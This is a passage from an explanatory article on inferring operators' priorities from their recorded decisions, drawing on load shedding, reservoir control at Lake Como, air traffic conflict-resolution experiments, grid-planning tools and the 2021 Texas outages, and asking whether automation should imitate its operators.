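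Real operators make mistakes, and they also act on facts that the log leaves out, so there may be no weights that explain every decision. The engineer then looks for the weights with the smallest misfit. Chan and colleagues describe several measures. One is the extra cost of the operators' plans over the cheapest plans available, averaged over all the recorded shortages:

misfit(w) = average of [C(w, x̂) − lowest C(w, x)]

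Another is the distance between the operators' plan and the nearest optimal one.

### What a shedding log can show

Give the housing and the factory a weight of 1, and let h be the unknown weight of the hospital. In a 4 MW shortage, an operator cuts the factory (5 MW) although cutting the hospital (4 MW) would have been enough. If the operator was minimising weighted cost, then

5 × 1 ≤ 4 × h, so h ≥ 1.25

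This is all the decision shows about the hospital. Other shortages give similar results, where p is the weight of the pumps:

| Shortage (MW) | Operator cuts | Alternative passed over | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Factory | Pumps | p ≥ 1.67 |
| 4 | Factory | Hospital | h ≥ 1.25 |
| 7 | Housing | Hospital and pumps | 4h + 3p ≥ 8 |
| 9 | Housing and factory | Hospital and factory | h ≥ 2 |

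The 7 MW shortage adds no information, since the bounds from the two smaller shortages already imply its condition. No shortage that can be covered by cutting the housing and the factory can give a bound higher than 2. A hospital weight of 2, a weight of 2,000 and a strict ranking would all fit a log of a thousand such shortages equally well.

These possibilities lead to very different decisions under uncertainty. In the earlier example of the overloaded line, the controller cuts power to the housing only if the probability that the hospital loses power is above 2/h. An engineer who took the lowest weight consistent with the log, h = 2, would therefore build a controller that leaves the housing on unless the hospital is certain to lose power.

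Shortages alone give an upper bound on h only if operators cut the hospital when another plan would have spared it, which operators who take the hospital seriously will not do. Precautionary decisions are more informative. If operators cut the housing to remove a 1 in 100 risk to the hospital, then 0.01 × 4h ≥ 8 and h is at least 200. If on another day they accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 and left the housing on, h is at most 20,000. A log of disconnections would not include the second decision, so the utility would also have to record the cuts that operators considered and rejected, along with the risk as they judged it at the time.

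*Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for inferring an operator's caution directly. In the model, a grid operator schedules power stations to stay within a risk limit even if forecast errors are somewhat worse than past data suggest. A single number sets how much worse, and the method recovers that number from the schedule. The researchers tested the method on a five-bus network and an 11-zone model of New York's grid.

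To use this method, an outsider must know every other number in the operator's model, have the same historical data and see a schedule that is exactly optimal. The risk limit must also have constrained the schedule. Otherwise, the operator would have chosen the same schedule with less caution, so the outsider cannot infer from it how cautious the operator was.

### Other explanations for the same log

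Suppose a log contains ten shortages of 4 MW. Operators cut the factory in nine of them and the hospital in one, because the hospital was testing its generator that day, but the log does not record the test. If the hospital's weight h is above 1.25, the hospital cut is worse than a factory cut by 4h − 5. If h is below 1.25, each of the nine factory cuts is worse than a hospital cut by 5 − 4h. At exactly 1.25, both cuts score 5, so all ten decisions count as optimal and the misfit is zero. The one unexplained entry has changed the conclusion from "at least 1.25" to "exactly 1.25", and a controller with that weight would rank cutting the hospital equal to cutting the factory.

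An engineer can also mistake a constraint for a preference. Suppose the breaker on the housing feeder is stuck during a 7 MW shortage, so the operators cut the pumps and the factory. An engineer who does not know about the breaker would derive the inequality 3p + 5 ≤ 8 and conclude that the pumps matter no more per megawatt than the housing. The mathematics does not distinguish the two explanations because, as Chan and colleagues show, an engineer can make a decision optimal either by adjusting the objective or by moving a constraint until the decision lies on its boundary. Most methods take either the objective or the constraints as known and estimate the other.

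On 25 May 2025, Entergy's transmission operators chose which lines to disconnect based on their effect on the overload, so the utility's log of customers who lost power that day is poor evidence of whom it would rather have spared.

Even when the constraints are known perfectly, a log may contain plenty of information about one part of the objective and almost none about another. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with costs in place of priorities. The team simulated one-day schedules for 12 power stations on a standard test network, with random outages and some randomness in the stations' bids. They then tried to use the schedule to infer each station's cost of producing one more megawatt-hour and its cost of starting up.

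The researchers trained a neural network on about 262,000 simulated schedules to estimate a probability distribution for each cost. The distributions for running costs were narrow and included the true values. Those for start-up costs were nearly as wide as the range the researchers had initially assumed, 500 to 10,000 euros. For comparison, they also used an inverse-optimisation program, which returned a single estimate for each cost. Its errors were larger, and it gave no indication of which estimates were reliable.

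An engineer who infers priorities should follow the first approach and report a range for each weight. For the hospital, the range would start at 2 and have no upper limit.

### Sequences of decisions

Many operating decisions make sense only as part of a sequence. Suppose a 7 MW shortage lasts several hours. The operators cut power to the pumps and the factory while the water tanks are full, then restore both and cut power to the housing once the tanks run low. If the engineer treats these as two separate decisions, the first implies a weight of p ≤ 1 and the second implies p ≥ 1, so the estimate is exactly 1. A controller using that weight might cut power to the pumps when the tanks are empty.

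Inverse reinforcement learning deals with such sequences. It starts from recorded behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be the best policy. The reward is usually a weighted sum

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

where s is the state of the system, a is the action and each φ measures one concern, such as homes without power or empty water tanks. If the state includes the water level, a single set of weights can explain both of the operators' decisions. If nobody recorded the level, the method has the same problem as before.

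Priorities inferred from sequences of decisions are also more ambiguous than those inferred from single decisions. *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) points out that a constant reward makes every policy optimal. To rule this out, it restricts the weights to positive numbers that add up to 1 and chooses the concerns so that no combination of them is constant.

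Their method needs only a log, without a simulator or any further experiments:

1. Fit a policy that predicts the operator's action from the state.
2. Estimate how a small change in this policy would alter the long-run total of each concern.
3. Find the weights at which these effects cancel out, because no small change can improve a policy that is already the best.

A simpler option is to stop after the first step and let the controller copy the operator. Likmeta and colleagues tested both approaches on ten people who drove on a simulated motorway for a total of five and a half hours. Their method sorted the drivers into four groups with different weights. Three drivers cared mainly about returning to the right-hand lane, with a weight of 0.76, and five cared almost entirely about a clear road ahead, with a weight of 0.91. A policy copied from one driver often failed to predict another driver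 in the same group, although both appeared to have the same priorities. Control rooms face a similar problem because their logs mix decisions from several shifts, and an average over operators with different priorities may not match what any of them would do.

### Sixty-five years at Lake Como

The best evidence from a real control task comes from reservoirs, where operators make a decision every day and keep records for decades. Likmeta and colleagues applied their method to the dam that regulates Lake Como in northern Italy. In spring and early summer, melting snow fills the lake. Farmers downstream want the operator to store this water for the summer, but a high lake can flood the city of Como, the lowest point on the shore. The operator's objectives are known, but not their relative importance.

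The team had daily lake levels, inflows and releases from 1946 to 2010. They gave the reward three parts: a penalty for supplying less water than users needed, a penalty for small releases when the lake was high (flood risk) and a penalty for large releases when it was low (drought risk). The inferred weights for the whole period were 0.47 for flood risk, 0.34 for water supply and 0.19 for drought risk. As a check, the team compared the historical record with computed policies, each optimal for a particular balance of flood control and supply. The record was close to the policies with good flood control and large supply deficits.

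The team then let the weights change between periods and had the program choose the years in which they changed. With five periods, the first two covered 1946 to 1959, when the dam was new and the operator seemed to be trying out policies. The later ones were quite different from each other:

- From 1960 to 1988, water supply had the largest weight, at 0.47, and flood risk had 0.33.
- From 1989 to 2002, flood risk had a weight of 0.94. The lake had reached its highest recorded level in the flood of 1987, and other floods followed.
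- From 2003 to 2010, drought risk had 0.59 and water supply 0.41, which left nothing for flood risk. The summers of 2003, 2005 and 2006 brought unprecedented droughts.

A controller trained on the whole record would use a flood weight of 0.47, which does not match any of these three periods.

The periods fit the history well, but the team chose five partly because that number was the easiest to interpret, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The team also asks why the flood period starts in 1989 rather than in 1988, straight after the flood. They warn that when nearly all the weight falls on one concern, the concerns were usually poorly chosen, and a weight of 0.94 is close to that.

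The zero weight for floods after 2003 is an especially doubtful guide to what the operator wanted. The lake is seldom high in a run of dry years, so the record has few decisions in which flood risk mattered. A controller that used this weight would ignore floods until the next wet year. Several people probably held the job over the 65 years, so some of the changes may reflect new staff rather than a change in any one person's priorities.

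Giuliani and Castelletti (2024), in *Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search*, inferred the balance between flood control and water supply for the same lake, then computed the best policy for that balance. In simulation, this policy closely reproduced the lake's observed behaviour. The inferred objective is therefore good enough to predict the operator, at least under conditions like those in the record, though other objectives might be too.

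Mason, Giuliani and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems*, argue that reservoir operators' priorities can change because a bad result on one objective leads them to give it more weight. They link this to availability bias, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when they can easily remember an example. They model the operator as a group of virtual negotiators, one for each objective, who periodically agree on a new policy. Each negotiator's behaviour depends on recent performance on its objective. The 2018 test used an artificial lake, but *Modelling Tradeoffs Evolution in Multipurpose Water Systems Operation* (Mason, Gazzotti and colleagues, 2015) applied the negotiation model to about 50 years of operation at Lake Como. The model reproduced the recorded releases well and captured changes in the operator's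 caution after very wet and very dry spells.

If this explanation is right, an engineer has to decide whether to encode the change. The operator may have learned after 1987 that floods were more likely than anyone had thought, in which case the controller should adopt the change. Or the operator may have overreacted to a vivid memory, and a controller trained on releases from the following years would repeat the overreaction indefinitely. The releases would look the same in both cases, so the engineer would have to ask the operators which priorities they endorse.

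### Tracking priorities as they change

Load shedding produces far less data on operators' decisions than running a reservoir does. Lincoln's staff shortened their rotation in one storm, and an engineer cannot tell from that single event at what temperature they would have kept to two hours. Including older shortages gives the engineer more decisions to work from, but some of them may reflect priorities that operators no longer hold.

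Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, studies how to estimate priorities that change gradually or jump after a disruption. One way is to fit all the periods together and penalise changes in the weights from one period to the next:

minimise Σ misfitₜ(wₜ) + λ Σ distance(wₜ, wₜ₋₁)

A large λ keeps the weights nearly constant, while setting λ = 0 makes each period a separate problem. Cha also gives a faster method that updates the estimate after each decision without reprocessing the whole history.

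Neither method can work unless the decisions contain enough information. Cha gives a sufficient condition based on a matrix that describes how each weight changes the direction in which the decision-maker would want to shift resources, after removing directions that the constraints block. If this matrix has full column rank, meaning that every change in the weights affects the remaining directions, only one set of weights near the true one explains the decision. Cha does not claim that the condition is necessary.

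A unique answer can still be unreliable. Cha shows that

error in the weights ≤ (r + δ) / σ

where r is the remaining misfit, δ is the disturbance from noise or imperfect decisions, and σ is the matrix's smallest singular value, which is low when some change in the weights barely affects the decision. If r + δ is 0.01 and σ is 0.5, the error is at most 0.02. If σ is 0.005, the error could be as large as 2.

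The hospital usually fails the condition because it is already fully supplied, so raising its weight changes nothing. Switching whole feeders causes a similar problem, since a small change in weights normally leaves the same feeders off. Cha's theory covers continuously divisible resources and leaves on-or-off choices to future work.

The tests used two artificial problems with known weights, one about sharing several resources and the other about dispatching power. When the rank condition held and there was no noise, the estimates matched the true weights to about 15 decimal places. When Cha deliberately broke the condition, again without noise, the average errors were 2.4 and 3.2. Faster drift increased the errors. After the largest sudden change, the estimates took about 146 steps to recover in the resource problem and had not recovered after 200 steps in the dispatch problem.

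Cha also compared the method that links successive estimates with one that never updates its weights and one that starts afresh in each period. The tests combined drift, noise and a sudden change. Each cell gives the result for the resource problem first and the dispatch problem second:

| Method | Average error in weights | Estimated movement of weights relative to true movement | Cumulative extra cost of decisions |
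|---|---|---|---|
| Linked estimates | 1.32; 2.51 | 0.96; 0.64 | 1,215; 2,503 |
| Fresh estimate each period | 1.30; 3.08 | 58; 95 | 1,917; 2,998 |
| Fixed weights | 1.78; 3.17 | 0; 0 | 2,480; 3,447 |

Fresh estimates were about as accurate as linked ones in the resource problem, but they varied far more than the true weights did and led to worse decisions. Operators would find such a controller hard to trust because its priorities would appear to change from one shortage to the next. Linking the estimates helps, but the dispatch results are still poor. The three weights in that problem lie between 0 and 2, so no two sets can be more than about 3.5 apart, and the best method was off by 2.5 on average. Real operators would add further noise because they do not always make the same choice in the same situation.

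### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Engineers who have no useful log can still infer priorities from the system's written objective. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed inverse reward design, which treats this objective as evidence about what its designers wanted. Designers usually test an objective in a few situations and adjust it until the system behaves well. The final objective shows what they want in those situations, but not necessarily elsewhere.

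The method works in two stages. First, it considers many possible true objectives w and asks how likely designers with each one would have been to write the stated objective w̃:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × value of the resulting behaviour in the test situations, judged by w)

β measures how good the designers are at choosing an objective that works. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability for each possible w. In the second stage, the system chooses a plan that does reasonably well even under the least favourable plausible objective. In the team's main example, designers write a reward for a simulated robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot then meets lava, which wasn't on any of their maps. A robot using inverse reward design goes round the lava, whereas one that took the reward literally would treat the lava as harmless.

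The four-feeder network shows how this could help. Suppose the designers tell the controller to cut as few megawatts as possible and test it on shortages of 5 and 13 MW. It cuts the factory in the first test and the factory and the housing in the second, as any operator would. The designers are satisfied, although a hospital weight of 8 explains these tests at least as well as a weight of 1. Then a 4 MW shortage occurs:

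| Plan | Cost if the hospital's weight is 1 | Cost if it is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the hospital | 4 | 32 |
| Cut the factory | 5 | 5 |

Taken literally, the stated objective cuts the hospital. A cautious controller compares the worst cases, 32 and 5, and cuts the factory.

The method assumes that the stated objective works well in the situations the designers had in mind, and that the system can identify those situations. It also assumes that the candidate objectives include the right one. If the model has no variable for the water level in the tanks, the controller cannot allow for the possibility that operators care about it.

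Caution also requires a safe option. The robot can go round the lava, but in a power shortage some customers must lose supply. Suppose the controller knows only that each of the four feeders could have a weight of 1 or 8. The worst case for any plan is then 8 times the megawatts it cuts. In a 7 MW shortage, the worst case is 64 for cutting the housing and 56 for cutting the hospital and the pumps, so the cautious controller cuts the hospital and the pumps, as the original objective did. The method protects the hospital only if the designers already know that the housing and the factory matter less.

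Without that knowledge, the range of plausible weights is more useful for warning operators. The controller can solve the problem for several sets of weights in that range and alert the operators when the resulting plans differ.

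## Should automation decide as its operators would?

An engineer who has worked out operators' priorities could build a controller that decides as they would. Air traffic researchers use the term strategic conformance for how closely a machine's solution matches the one its operator would choose. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, distinguishes a match in the solution from a match in the reasoning behind it. Operators usually see only the solution, and they tend to assume that a machine that reaches the same answer has reasoned as they do.

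A program can make the same choice as an operator on one network but not on another. When supply to the four-feeder network is 7 MW short, a program that always cuts the largest feeder that covers the shortage would cut off the housing, as would an operator protecting the hospital. On a network where the hospital had the largest feeder, the same program would cut off the hospital.

### Priorities, styles and habits

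Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are approaching a crossing point at right angles. Westin describes several safe ways to keep them apart. Controllers often turn one aircraft behind the other, because the pair then needs less monitoring. Some turn both aircraft slightly, so they share the detour. An optimiser could produce any of these solutions, depending on how its designers weigh fuel, distance and delay.

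Keeping aircraft safely apart is a priority because it concerns what must be protected. Choosing between equally safe manoeuvres is a matter of style. A habit is something an operator does regularly without a reason they would defend, and an error is a choice they would take back if they saw its consequences.

Operators can make the same decision for different reasons. In a 7 MW shortage, cutting either the housing or both the pumps and the factory would free 8 MW. Anna cuts the housing because she wants to protect the water supply. Ben cuts it because he would rather open one breaker than two, and Carl because it is at the top of his screen. Their logs are identical. But if new software opened both breakers with one command, Ben would be willing to cut the pumps and the factory, while Anna would still object.

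Some styles have a good reason. Opening fewer breakers leaves fewer chances for a mistake, which is why TenneT's objectives include limits on switching. A reasonable test is whether the operator can say what the preference protects and would want colleagues to respect it too. Anna's preference passes this test, Carl's fails, and Ben's passes if extra switching adds risk.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

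MUFASA, a European research project, tested whether air traffic controllers would accept a machine that solved problems exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers simulated one. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, three of them trainees, first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. About two weeks later they worked through the same scenarios with advice they believed came from a program. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's different but safe one. The team had rotated the traffic and renamed the exit points, and the controllers said afterwards they had not recognised the replays.

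Controllers accepted 76.2 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. Yet *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's summary of the follow-up project, reports that they rejected 61 of 256 of their own solutions. One chapter of Westin's thesis gives the number as 64.

Traffic load affected acceptance almost as much as whose solution the advice presented. Controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of all advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that time pressure led them to evaluate the advice less fully. Acceptance is therefore an imperfect measure of whether the advice suited them.

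Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the cause of the rejections in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a study of 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine in training. They tested whether controllers were inconsistent, whether they distrusted machines in particular, and whether the display made the advice hard to understand.

Inconsistency is the best-supported explanation. All 14 controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times without knowing it was a repeat. Seven always steered the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, four always steered it in front, and three did each twice. The details varied more, and only three controllers always turned the same aircraft to the right. If a controller goes behind half the time, a replay of one earlier run can easily differ from what they would choose today.

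Controllers' stated preferences also differed from their actions. Seven controllers sent one aircraft, A, behind the other, B, in all four runs. In a questionnaire afterwards, no controller named that as their preferred solution, and four named sending B behind A. A program based on the questionnaire would therefore have differed from one based on the recordings.

The test of distrust was inconclusive. The five experienced controllers received some advice labelled as a colleague's and some labelled as a machine's, and accepted 19 of the 20 items. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The controllers rated the "human" solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels.

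The display made no measurable difference to acceptance either. The nine trainees used two versions, one of which showed at a glance how changes of speed would affect each conflict. They found that version easier to understand, but accepted the same share of advice with both. They accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be chance.

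### Personal, group and optimised advice

MAHALO, which built on MUFASA, replaced the replays with computer models. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Faulty data ruled out two of them, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. Several weeks later they received three kinds of advice on two of those scenarios:

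- Personal advice followed the controller's own pattern of solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on all the controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice ignored their solutions. A learning program chose it to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The researchers had planned to train a personal model for each controller, but 36 conflicts were too few for the models to learn reliably. They instead built each model by hand from whatever the controller had done consistently. Some of these patterns were weak, because most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart the two aircraft ended up.

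The results depended on the place and the scenario:

| Site and scenario | Separation the optimised advice aimed for (nautical miles) | Controllers' agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 | Higher for optimised than for personal or group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 | Higher for personal and optimised than for group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 | Higher for personal and group than for optimised |

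The optimised advice differed between the two countries, even though the scenarios were the same, because the team had given the program different options to choose from. In Italy, the advice was to make small turns early. In Sweden, it came later and kept the aircraft about twice as far apart as the minimum of 5 nautical miles, and controllers often reduced the gap. Because the two kinds of optimised advice were quite different, the experiment cannot show whether controllers prefer optimised solutions in general.

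The "personal" label is also doubtful. In scenario A in Italy, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to what they would have done than the advice built from their own solutions. This result casts more doubt on the hand-built models than on personalisation.

Each kind of advice came with three levels of explanation. The simplest was a line showing the new heading. The next added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also included text stating the target separation. More explanation did not raise acceptance overall, and acceptance trended slightly downward. In scenario B in Italy, more explanation raised agreement with group advice and lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice.

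A likely reason is that the explanation helped controllers notice when the advice did not suit them. The team split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice's target. With the full explanation in scenario B in Italy, the median change in separation was zero in the closer half and 2.57 nautical miles in the other half. Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should help people judge whether advice fits the situation, and that better understanding does not necessarily lead to more agreement. A utility that judged its explanations by how many plans operators accepted could end up removing the useful ones.

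### The argument for imitation

The argument for building automation that decides as its operators would has three premises:

1. Operators know priorities that nobody has written down.
2. Their choices express those priorities.
3. Operators use advice that resembles their own choices.

If all three are true, a machine that imitates operators will respect priorities that its designers never heard about, and people will use it.

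Neither project tested the first premise directly. Every solution in the MUFASA experiment was safe, and the simulated sector contained little that an unwritten priority could protect. Real operations provide better support. The Lincoln staff, for example, shortened their rotation in the cold. MAHALO adds a little support, because controllers cared about separation distances well above the legal minimum. A controller who aims for 9 nautical miles may be allowing for something the rules leave out, such as a pilot's slow response, or may just like more space.

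The second premise is the weakest. Controllers rejected nearly a quarter of their own solutions, and many solved the same conflict in different ways. When several solutions are equally safe, people have no strong reason to pick the same one each time, so much of this variation probably reflects no priority. Inverse optimisation would still treat each choice as evidence of what the controllers valued. In the follow-up study, controllers were more consistent in broad strategy, such as going behind or in front, than in the exact turn. An engineer who imitates operators should therefore copy their decisions only at the level of detail at which they are consistent.

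Consistency is not enough either. Carl always cuts the feeder at the top of his screen, and a program could learn that habit perfectly. Westin and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a machine that conforms to its operators will sometimes reproduce their errors.

MUFASA supports the third premise, at least for advice that people see for the first time. Kent and colleagues also report that controllers' trust falls when routes look erratic to them. But the effect was small among the Swedish trainees and did not show among the experienced controllers, who accepted almost everything. In MAHALO, the effect depended on the scenario. Controllers in MUFASA also accepted more than half of their colleagues' solutions, so people can work with advice they would not have thought of.

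Even if the third premise were fully true, it would show only that operators use advice that resembles their own choices, and bad advice can resemble those choices too. Westin warns that conformity can raise trust regardless of how well a system performs. MUFASA could not measure this risk because it included no unsafe advice. A conforming machine might well increase automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, because operators have little reason to question a plan that looks familiar.

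Imitating each operator separately could also make teamwork harder, because controllers often work in pairs and hand traffic over to colleagues, who need to understand what is happening and why. Westin notes that training in such jobs tries to make people work alike. The objection is stronger for load shedding, because a dialysis patient's electricity should not depend on who is on shift. A utility could reasonably let each operator choose how the software groups switching actions, but it should set one order for protecting loads that applies to every operator.

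### When the optimiser finds something better

Operators are usually better at judging what matters than at picking the best of thousands of possible actions. An optimiser can search far more of those actions than they can, so making it imitate their choices loses much of its value.

Whether a different plan is really better depends on the measure. Let fᵢ be the loss on the operators' priority i. A plan y is clearly better than the operators' plan x if

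fᵢ(y) ≤ fᵢ(x) for every i, and fᵢ(y) < fᵢ(x) for at least one i

In the 7 MW shortage, a fixed order of disconnection cuts both the housing and the factory. Cutting the housing alone is clearly better, so the optimiser should do that even if the operator would follow the fixed order. Cutting the hospital and the pumps instead would spare the housing, but it is not clearly better than the fixed order because those two loads matter most, and the operator has a good reason to refuse it.

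The test covers only recorded priorities. If an operator refuses a plan that scores better on all of them, the operator may be acting from habit, or the list may be missing something. For example, the factory may make oxygen for the hospital, and its night shift may be about to finish a batch. The refusal and the operator's reason are worth recording because they identify a specific case where the operator disagrees with the encoded priorities, which a machine that only imitated the operator would not reveal.

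The optimiser's model can also be wrong, which is harder for an operator to notice when the plan is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar plan also takes longer to check, and colleagues may not know how to continue it. These drawbacks justify some preference for familiar plans when the alternative is only slightly better. An engineer can encode this preference by setting a minimum improvement that a change must offer before the machine suggests it.

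In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) draw a similar conclusion from MAHALO. They advise against making imitation the main aim, because a model of an individual controller can make the whole system perform worse. They say future systems should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain why when they depart from those preferences. They suggest letting controllers adjust the target separation. That seems reasonable above the legal minimum, although larger separations use up airspace that other aircraft may need.

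Westin and colleagues propose starting with advice that closely matches each operator and reducing the match as trust grows. This would help because people may not use a system until they trust it, yet may need to use it before they can trust it. But the trust would come from solutions the operators could have found themselves, which are little evidence that the machine's unfamiliar solutions are sound. A utility that did this should test the unfamiliar advice separately and tell operators when the program changes.

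### Showing what is permitted

A different approach is to show operators the system's limits and let them find their own solution. A solution-space display does this by showing which actions would keep the system within those limits. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes several versions for air traffic. One marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, another marks the dangerous stretches of a planned route, and a third shows where a controller can safely add a turning point. The control centre in Maastricht introduced a display of the first kind in 2024.

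A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose two aircraft fly at the same speed on a collision course and are D nautical miles apart. If one of them turns at once by an angle θ and the other flies straight on, the closest they come is

d = D × sin(θ/2)

If the aircraft are approaching at right angles and each is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point, D is 56.6 nautical miles. To keep them 5 nautical miles apart, the turn must be at least 10.1 degrees. The display would therefore mark every heading within about 10 degrees of the current one as forbidden. A controller who prefers a gap of 8 nautical miles can turn the aircraft 16 degrees, and one who prefers 10.5 can turn it 21 degrees, in either direction. The software enforces the shared limit without requiring data on each controller's preferences.

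With the display, the quality of the choice still depends on the controller. Zou and colleagues note that such tools often fail to produce the best solution and do not necessarily make traffic flow more efficiently. Their program searches the permitted space for a low-delay route with several turning points. In tests on a Dutch sector, its fastest version took about 3 milliseconds per route, so a controller could try alternatives without waiting. They have not yet tested whether controllers understand its routes better.

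A display can also influence what people do. After the MUFASA trials, several controllers said they had felt "driven" by the display and had assessed conflicts less thoroughly when busy. The display also shows everything outside the forbidden zones as equally acceptable, so a priority that nobody has encoded is missing from the screen, just as it would be from an optimiser.

For the four feeders, a solution-space display could list the 12 combinations that cover a 7 MW shortage. The wastewater plant with 66 sheddable loads has about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations, far too many to show, so operators of such systems need a program to pick out a few worth considering.

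### Offering several plans

GridOptions, which TenneT developed for its Dutch control room, does this for rerouting power. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine substations where operators can change how lines connect. On the evening before each day, operators check whether any line would be overloaded. The tool weighs line loading against the amount and complexity of switching, without asking operators for the weights:

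1. It calculates the line loadings for every permitted layout at each time of day.
2. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits for long periods.
3. It draws many random sets of weights and, for each set, finds the sequences of layouts with the lowest weighted cost over the day.
4. It groups the results by the substations involved and picks a few from each group, including the best on each objective.
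5. It checks the remaining 20 to 30 plans with the simulator that operators already use, and shows them side by side.

An operator choosing among the plans can use information the program did not have. The operator can also see how much one plan lowers the peak loading in return for, say, two more switching actions, so nobody has to decide in advance how to weigh one against the other.

Random weights can miss a good compromise. Suppose one plain plan needs no switching and loads a line to 100 per cent, another needs one action and loads it to 92 per cent, and a third needs two actions and loads it to 80 per cent. If each action counts the same as c percentage points of loading, the totals are 100, 92 + c and 80 + 2c, and the lowest is best. The one-action plan beats the first only if c is below 8, and beats the third only if c is above 12. No value of c meets both conditions, so this plan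 can never rank first, although an operator might well prefer it. GridOptions reduces this risk by keeping several of the best plans for each set of weights.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans from their tool often reduced the loading on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent compared with leaving the layout unchanged. The plans also improved significantly on those that operators often considered. A model trained to imitate operators' past decisions would probably have missed them. The evidence is still limited, because it comes from the tool's developers, who left a systematic analysis of many congested days for later.

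Offering a new set of plans every day was also too demanding, because operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it and the calculations took too long. In its first deployment, the tool therefore evaluated a fixed shortlist each day. The team planned to update the shortlist only occasionally, for instance once a month, after studying many past days and discussing new plans with operators. This gives up some of the possible improvement, but operators can learn the plans before they need them and raise objections while there is still time to discuss them.

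*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* classifies GridOptions as "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. The aim is to avoid both blind acceptance and blanket refusal. This fits what the MAHALO controllers wanted. According to *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an account from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, they were open to using the system but reluctant to accept every solution without inspecting it first.

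Tools that optimise network layouts are spreading. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found them partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, with documented savings of up to 100 million dollars. In most cases a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators, so the people comparing the plans are not running the grid at the same time.

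A utility could prepare its load-shedding plans in the same way, with a shortlist for each size of shortage and season. For the 7 MW shortage, the list would include one plan that cuts the housing and another that cuts the pumps and the factory, with the hours of water left in the tanks shown beside the second. But GridOptions is used the evening before, when operators can wait up to an hour for an answer. According to Cocchioni and colleagues, air traffic controllers in time-critical situations generally want any workable solution and may not want to spend effort understanding it. For such situations, operators have to compare the plans in advance, and the shortlist has to be short enough for them to remember.

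## When protected loads are missed or cannot all be served

Operators who compare shedding plans in advance still rely on a list of loads to protect. Such a list can fail in three ways, all of which happened in Texas in February 2021. It may omit a vital load, so that operators cut it without knowing what it does. It may be so long that cutting the remaining feeders would not cover the shortage. Or it may be out of date a day into an emergency, for instance because a hospital's generator has run out of fuel. Adding loads to the list corrects an omission but leaves fewer feeders to cut.

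### Three days of load shedding in Texas

The main official account of the storm is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC. Cold and ice disabled power stations, leaving an average of 34,000 MW, nearly half of the state's record winter demand, unavailable for more than two days. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered the first power cuts at 1:20 am on 15 February. By that evening it had ordered 20,000 MW of cuts, and it did not tell utilities to restore the last of the load until just before midnight on 17 February.

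The neighbouring grid operators, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool, together imported nearly 13,000 MW. At the worst points, MISO shed 700 MW and the Southwest Power Pool shed 2,718 MW, for a few hours each. ERCOT has few connections to other grids, so it had to cover most of its shortfall by cutting off customers. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

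FERC and NERC concluded that the grid operators were right to order load shedding, because the alternative was an uncontrolled collapse. The problems were which feeders the utilities cut and how few they had left to rotate outages among.

### Gas sites missing from the lists

Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and the wells, processing plants and compressors that supply it need electricity. Compressors used to run on gas from the field, but after Texas deregulated its electricity market in the early 2000s, cheaper power led companies to install electric ones. This created a loop:

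1. Power stations fail in the cold, and ERCOT orders load shedding.
2. Utilities cut feeders that supply gas wells, processing plants and compressors.
3. Less gas reaches the power stations.
4. More power stations stop, and ERCOT has to order more shedding.

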